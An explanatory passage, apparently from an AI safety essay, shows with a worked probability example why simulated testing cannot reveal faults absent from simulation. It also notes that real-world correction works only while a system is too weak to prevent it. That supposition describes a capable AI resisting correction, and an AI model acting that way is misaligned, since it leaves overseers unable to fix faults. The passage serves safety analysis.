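Testing in simulation can make a system safer, but only by revealing faults that appear in the simulation. Suppose a system has two independent faults, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster on its first real use. One also appears in 1% of simulated runs, and the other never appears in simulation. Without testing, the total risk is about 2%. With 300 simulated runs, researchers have a 95% chance of finding the first fault, and if they can always repair what they find, the risk falls to about 1.05%. That is a large improvement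 for some computer time. But another million runs would only bring the risk down to 1%, because they can't reveal the second fault.

To find that fault, developers have to let the system act in the real world while they can still correct it. They could start the garden robot with hand shears instead of a chainsaw, in the garden of somebody who has agreed to the risk. This approach works for more capable systems only while they are too weak to prevent the correction, so the results describe a weaker system than the one developers will have no second chance to correct.
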